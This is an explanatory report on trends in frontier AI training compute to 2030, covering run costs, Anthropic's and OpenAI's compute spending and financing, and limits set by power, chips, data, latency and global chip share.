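No run since then is known to have cost more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database up to July 2026, which cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4. With less than a month left before 2027, nobody has confirmed a billion-dollar run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

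At Grok 4's price per FLOP, a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $1 billion. The 4x-a-year trend implies a run of about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026, which would cost around $3.5 billion, or less on newer chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of the 2026 Claude models used, would cost about $100 million. Anthropic's costs may differ, but it now spends about $100 million on compute every day.

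### What companies spend on compute

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarterly figure is more than the $8.9 billion the company spent in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

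Part of the jump reflects higher prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that $5 billion of the third-quarter compute came from short-term contracts. Anthropic says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, so its spending has probably grown faster than the amount of compute it receives.

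This money pays for far more than final training runs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for users.

OpenAI has the larger budget, but its spending is growing more slowly, at about 3x a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, gave the same figure in testimony.

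Carey considered $20 billion the most that a private company could spend on one run. OpenAI's total for 2026 is $50 billion, although that covers all of the company's compute. Raising the limit to $50 billion would have extended the old trend by only about six months. Under the newer trend, the cost of the largest run would grow 2.4x a year from Grok 4's $490 million and would not reach $20 billion until late 2029.

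Budgets have grown this much because AI companies' revenue has grown. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

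Anthropic therefore spent almost 60% of its revenue that quarter on compute. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on short-term compute and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the charge, it would still have made an operating profit.

### Whether financing will become the limit

The largest projects cost more than the companies earn, so they also depend on borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch has since identified nearly $50 billion that investors lent for the plan, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

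About $34.5 billion of that is for Google TPUs. A company created for the deal, rather than Anthropic, borrows this money from investors, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. The chip company Broadcom benefits commercially when more TPUs go into use. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

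Investors accepted lower interest rates in return for that protection. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75%, while some investors were willing to lend $4.5 billion without a guarantee at 8.5%. The difference of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because holders of the guaranteed debt also get their money back first.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers. The data center company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack cannot pay the rent.

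Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to extend the TPU arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts of computing equipment by 2028. The first deal financed a little over one gigawatt. At the same price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion.

This is good evidence that lenders would finance one fast-growing company in early 2026, but weaker evidence that they would finance deals many times larger. Lenders rely on Broadcom or Google to absorb losses on most of the debt, and both companies can absorb only so much. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending at five large technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

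Anthropic's obligations have also grown. Nolan reports commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, compared with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The commitments are not all due at once, but Anthropic will need years of high revenue to pay them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must still pay for the compute if its customers leave, which they can do at any time.

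Even if lenders keep funding it, Anthropic's spending cannot keep growing 4x a year for long. At that pace, it would rise from an annual rate of about $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to $640 billion in two years and about $2.6 trillion in three.

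## Can power, chips, data and latency support the trend to 2030?

A training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, will probably be physically possible by the end of 2030. Epoch AI made that estimate in August 2024 in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, and the industry has since added chips and data centers fast enough to remain on track for a run of that size. Sustaining growth of 4x a year for the whole period would be harder, because the leading companies have kept that pace partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

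Epoch estimated how much of each resource one company could devote to a single run in 2030, then worked out how many FLOP that would allow. It assumed a run would last two to nine months. The table gives chips in H100-equivalents, where one equals the computing power of an Nvidia H100, and data in tokens, the short pieces a model divides text into.

| Limit | What one run could use | Largest run (FLOP) |
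|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays that extra chips cannot remove | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

### Power

Epoch started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each H100 needs up to 1,700 watts, including servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. With the same equipment and schedule, it would need 135 gigawatts, more than a quarter of average US power generation.

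Epoch expected three changes to keep power demand from rising the full 5,000-fold over Llama's 27 megawatts. Chips were becoming 1.28 times more energy-efficient each year, which would cut power by a factor of about 4 by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve it again. Runs were also getting 20% longer each year, so by 2030 they would last about three times as long and need a third of the power at any moment for the same compute. Together these changes would reduce power demand by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

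A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need a lot of power for a single site. US data centers of all kinds used about 20 gigawatts in 2024, and a very large aluminum smelter uses about one. Epoch thought a campus of up to 5 gigawatts was possible by 2030, but a campus that size would have to train for more than 300 days to complete the run.

A company could instead spread the run over several sites. Epoch expected US data center capacity to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 30 of the 90 going to AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts.

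The distance between sites would add little delay, because they can work on separate portions of the data and exchange results only after each batch, the group of examples that the model processes before its internal numbers change. Even on an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber, the signals' travel time would add only about a tenth of a second to each exchange. The links must also carry very large amounts of data, but Epoch expected them to support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

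Companies could also pay for new power plants. Epoch estimated that these would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, so money would not be the main difficulty. But new transmission lines take about ten years to build, and new plants waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. Epoch therefore based its range on existing growth forecasts and left out any emergency building program.

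### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, the total supply would have to be about 100 million. Forecasters expected Nvidia to ship only 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

Epoch expected shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into a finished chip, but not of the processors themselves. It projected that the number of chips produced would grow 30% to 100% a year. In the middle case, a single run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

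Epoch identified the right bottlenecks. Packaging and memory did limit production in 2025, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Data

A common rule of thumb for making the best use of a given amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens of data per parameter, which is one of the model's adjustable internal numbers. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training that model on all of this text would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP (6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion). By the same rule, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need more than 800 trillion tokens, so web text alone would not be enough.

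Images and video could fill the gap. The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, they would add roughly 400 trillion tokens and raise the limit to about 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch's summary suggests that such data could triple the supply, but these central figures come closer to doubling it. The number of tokens per image is very uncertain, with plausible values from 2 to 290, and nobody knows how much video would improve a model's reasoning.

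Epoch's range excludes synthetic data, which AI models generate. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch roughly estimated that generating a whole training set this way would double the compute a run needs.

Synthetic data became much more important soon afterwards, when developers began training reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Its reasoning training started from tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and produced trillions of tokens of new data. Epoch AI expects public text to run out before 2030, possibly before 2027, but doesn't expect this to stop compute from growing.

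### Latency

Some steps in training must happen one after another, however many chips a company has. A language model processes data in layers, and each layer must wait for the one before. Epoch counted eight successive operations per layer for each batch, four on the way forward through the network and four on the way back. Each operation takes at least 14 microseconds, so every layer adds about 110 microseconds per batch.

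Communication delays add up as models grow, because larger models have more layers and need more data. Larger batches reduce the number of delays, but beyond a certain size they barely speed up learning. Epoch calculated that a nine-month run with batches of 60 million tokens could reach about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP if all communication stayed inside one server. Communication between servers raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, still 35 times the size of the run Epoch considered feasible.

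### Why Epoch settled on 2 × 10²⁹

Power and chips are the tightest of the four limits. Power across several sites could support a run of between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and the estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP falls within that range. The existing trend gave the same figure, since the largest runs had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and six more years of growth at 4x a year would multiply that by about 4,000. Epoch had found no physical reason for the trend to break before 2030. It did not try to establish whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars the cluster would cost.

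Training compute would have to grow about 3x a year to get from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. At 4x a year, it would reach 10³⁰ FLOP, five times as much. But if no larger run has happened since Grok 4, the lost time has raised the growth needed to reach even 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP from about 3x to about 4.4x a year.

### What companies have built since 2024

Companies now have data centers large enough for much bigger runs than Grok 4's. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. The estimate rests on ten data points, and simulating errors in them gave growth rates from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. Epoch expected Colossus 2, a site built by xAI (now part of SpaceX), to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. A site of that size could complete a training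 run of nearly 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than ten times Grok 4's, in 100 days at 30% of its top 8-bit speed. But several companies share Colossus 2, so a single run may not get the whole site.

Power at the largest sites has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The largest site by power in November 2026 was Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, where the computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin as the largest under construction, expected to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Cooling and other overheads add about 20%, bringing the total to 2.7 gigawatts, well within the 1 to 5 gigawatts that Epoch had forecast for 2030.

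It is still less than half of the 6 gigawatts in the worked example, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably have to span several campuses. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data center. But Epoch noted in June 2026 that developers still rarely joined campuses into one cluster and had demonstrated it only below the frontier.

Chip production has grown within the range Epoch AI forecast in 2024. Epoch assumed that the number of chips produced would grow 1.3x to 2x a year and that each year's chips would be 1.44 times faster, so total computing power would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. In October 2026, it reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation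 of chips.

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity has recently grown 2.6x a year. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million, the supply needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, before the end of 2027.

OpenAI's capacity has grown even faster, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the company's computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years, or 4x a year. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, half of its capacity would be enough to power the 6-gigawatt run three years early, though the company also needs compute for its users and experiments.

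### Runs cannot keep getting longer

Part of the past growth in training compute came from a source that is running out. Epoch AI broke down the growth of the largest runs since 2018 into three components:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.5x to 1.91x |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |

If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow only 2.4x a year from the other two sources. *AI in 2030* explains that this might happen because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run risks being out of date when it finishes. Recent frontier runs have reportedly settled at about two months.

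Epoch's power estimate of 6 gigawatts assumed that training runs would become three times as long. If they still last 72 days, as Llama's did, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 17 gigawatts. That is twice what Epoch expected the largest company to have available for one run, but still within Epoch's range of estimates.

Companies can make up for this by building clusters faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading clusters had doubled every nine months, or 2.5x a year. If training compute grew at that rate from Grok 4, with run length constant, the largest run would reach only about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2030. At the 3.3x a year seen at single sites since August 2024, it would reach about 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. So 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is possible without longer runs only if construction continues at close to its recent pace.

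### Larger clusters take longer to build

Epoch AI has also argued that growth will slow because each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the resulting model. A very large data center with its own power plant takes two to three years to build. Equipping a company with $300 billion worth of compute may require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next, so longer projects mean slower growth. On the current trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but by this reasoning it would arrive around 2035.

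Epoch acknowledged that the delay per tenfold increase might be only half as long. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days. Epoch had cited Meta's Hyperion campus as a project that would take four or five years and finish in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects completion in 2028, which is evidence against the longer delay. OpenAI's spending is also growing faster than the 2.2x a year Epoch assumed in its projection.

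Epoch AI's tracking also shows the largest data centers going from empty land to operation in under two years. That answers only part of the argument, because Epoch counts from the first visible work on the site, and planning, permits and fundraising can come before that.

Construction seems to be causing a pause in the growth of the largest AI data center's computing power. Epoch expects no site to have meaningfully more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two much larger sites, with about 3.5 and 3.7 million H100-equivalents, should then return the largest site's computing power to its earlier trend by January 2028. Delays are more likely than early completion, so the pause could last longer.

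### The leading companies are taking a larger share of the world's chips

The best argument for a slowdown is that the leading AI companies can't increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows indefinitely. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing 4x a year, while the world's total grew about 3x. A company can grow faster than the total supply for a while by outbidding other customers, but not once it uses most of that supply.

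In You's example, two companies together start with 20% of the world's capacity. If their capacity grows 4x a year and the world's grows 3x, their share rises by a third each year, doubling to 40% in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. If the world's capacity grows only 2.6x a year, they reach 80% in a little over three years.

The limit comes sooner if the other leading developers grow as fast. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI division had a combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Josh You estimated that about 16 million were operating worldwide, so the five companies had about 38% of the total. If their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, they would need every AI chip in the world by the spring of 2029.

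After that, the leaders could keep growing their compute 4x a year only if the whole industry did too. You calculated that spending on AI chips and data centers would have to more than double every year, even with computing getting cheaper. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of the world's current economic output. You considered this feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

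*AI in 2030* gives a more optimistic forecast. It projects that training compute will keep growing 4x to 5x a year and that the largest runs will reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, using around 10 gigawatts. It estimates that the world's computing capacity is growing more slowly, at 2.3x a year. But a frontier run used only about 2.5% of that capacity in 2025, so single runs have plenty of room to grow faster than total capacity by using a larger share of it.

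Whether there will be enough chips depends on how fast training compute grows. If runs stay the same length and the world's computing capacity grows 2.3x a year, five years of 3x annual growth in training compute would raise a single run's share of that capacity from 2.5% to about 9%. At 4x a year, the share would reach about 40%, more than any one company is likely to control. At 5x, the run would need more chips than would exist. The industry's expected growth can therefore support the 3x a year needed to get from Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP much more easily than the 4x to 5x that *AI in 2030* projects.

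You's argument is also about a company's total compute, which limits its largest run only indirectly. A company that runs out of new chips can move existing ones from experiments or customers to training, and Epoch estimated that this could sustain growth of 5x a year for one or two years. By You's account, the estimates of each company's compute are tentative, and You did not predict a sudden stop in 2029. Even if spending stopped rising, each year's purchases would add to the stock of chips for several years.
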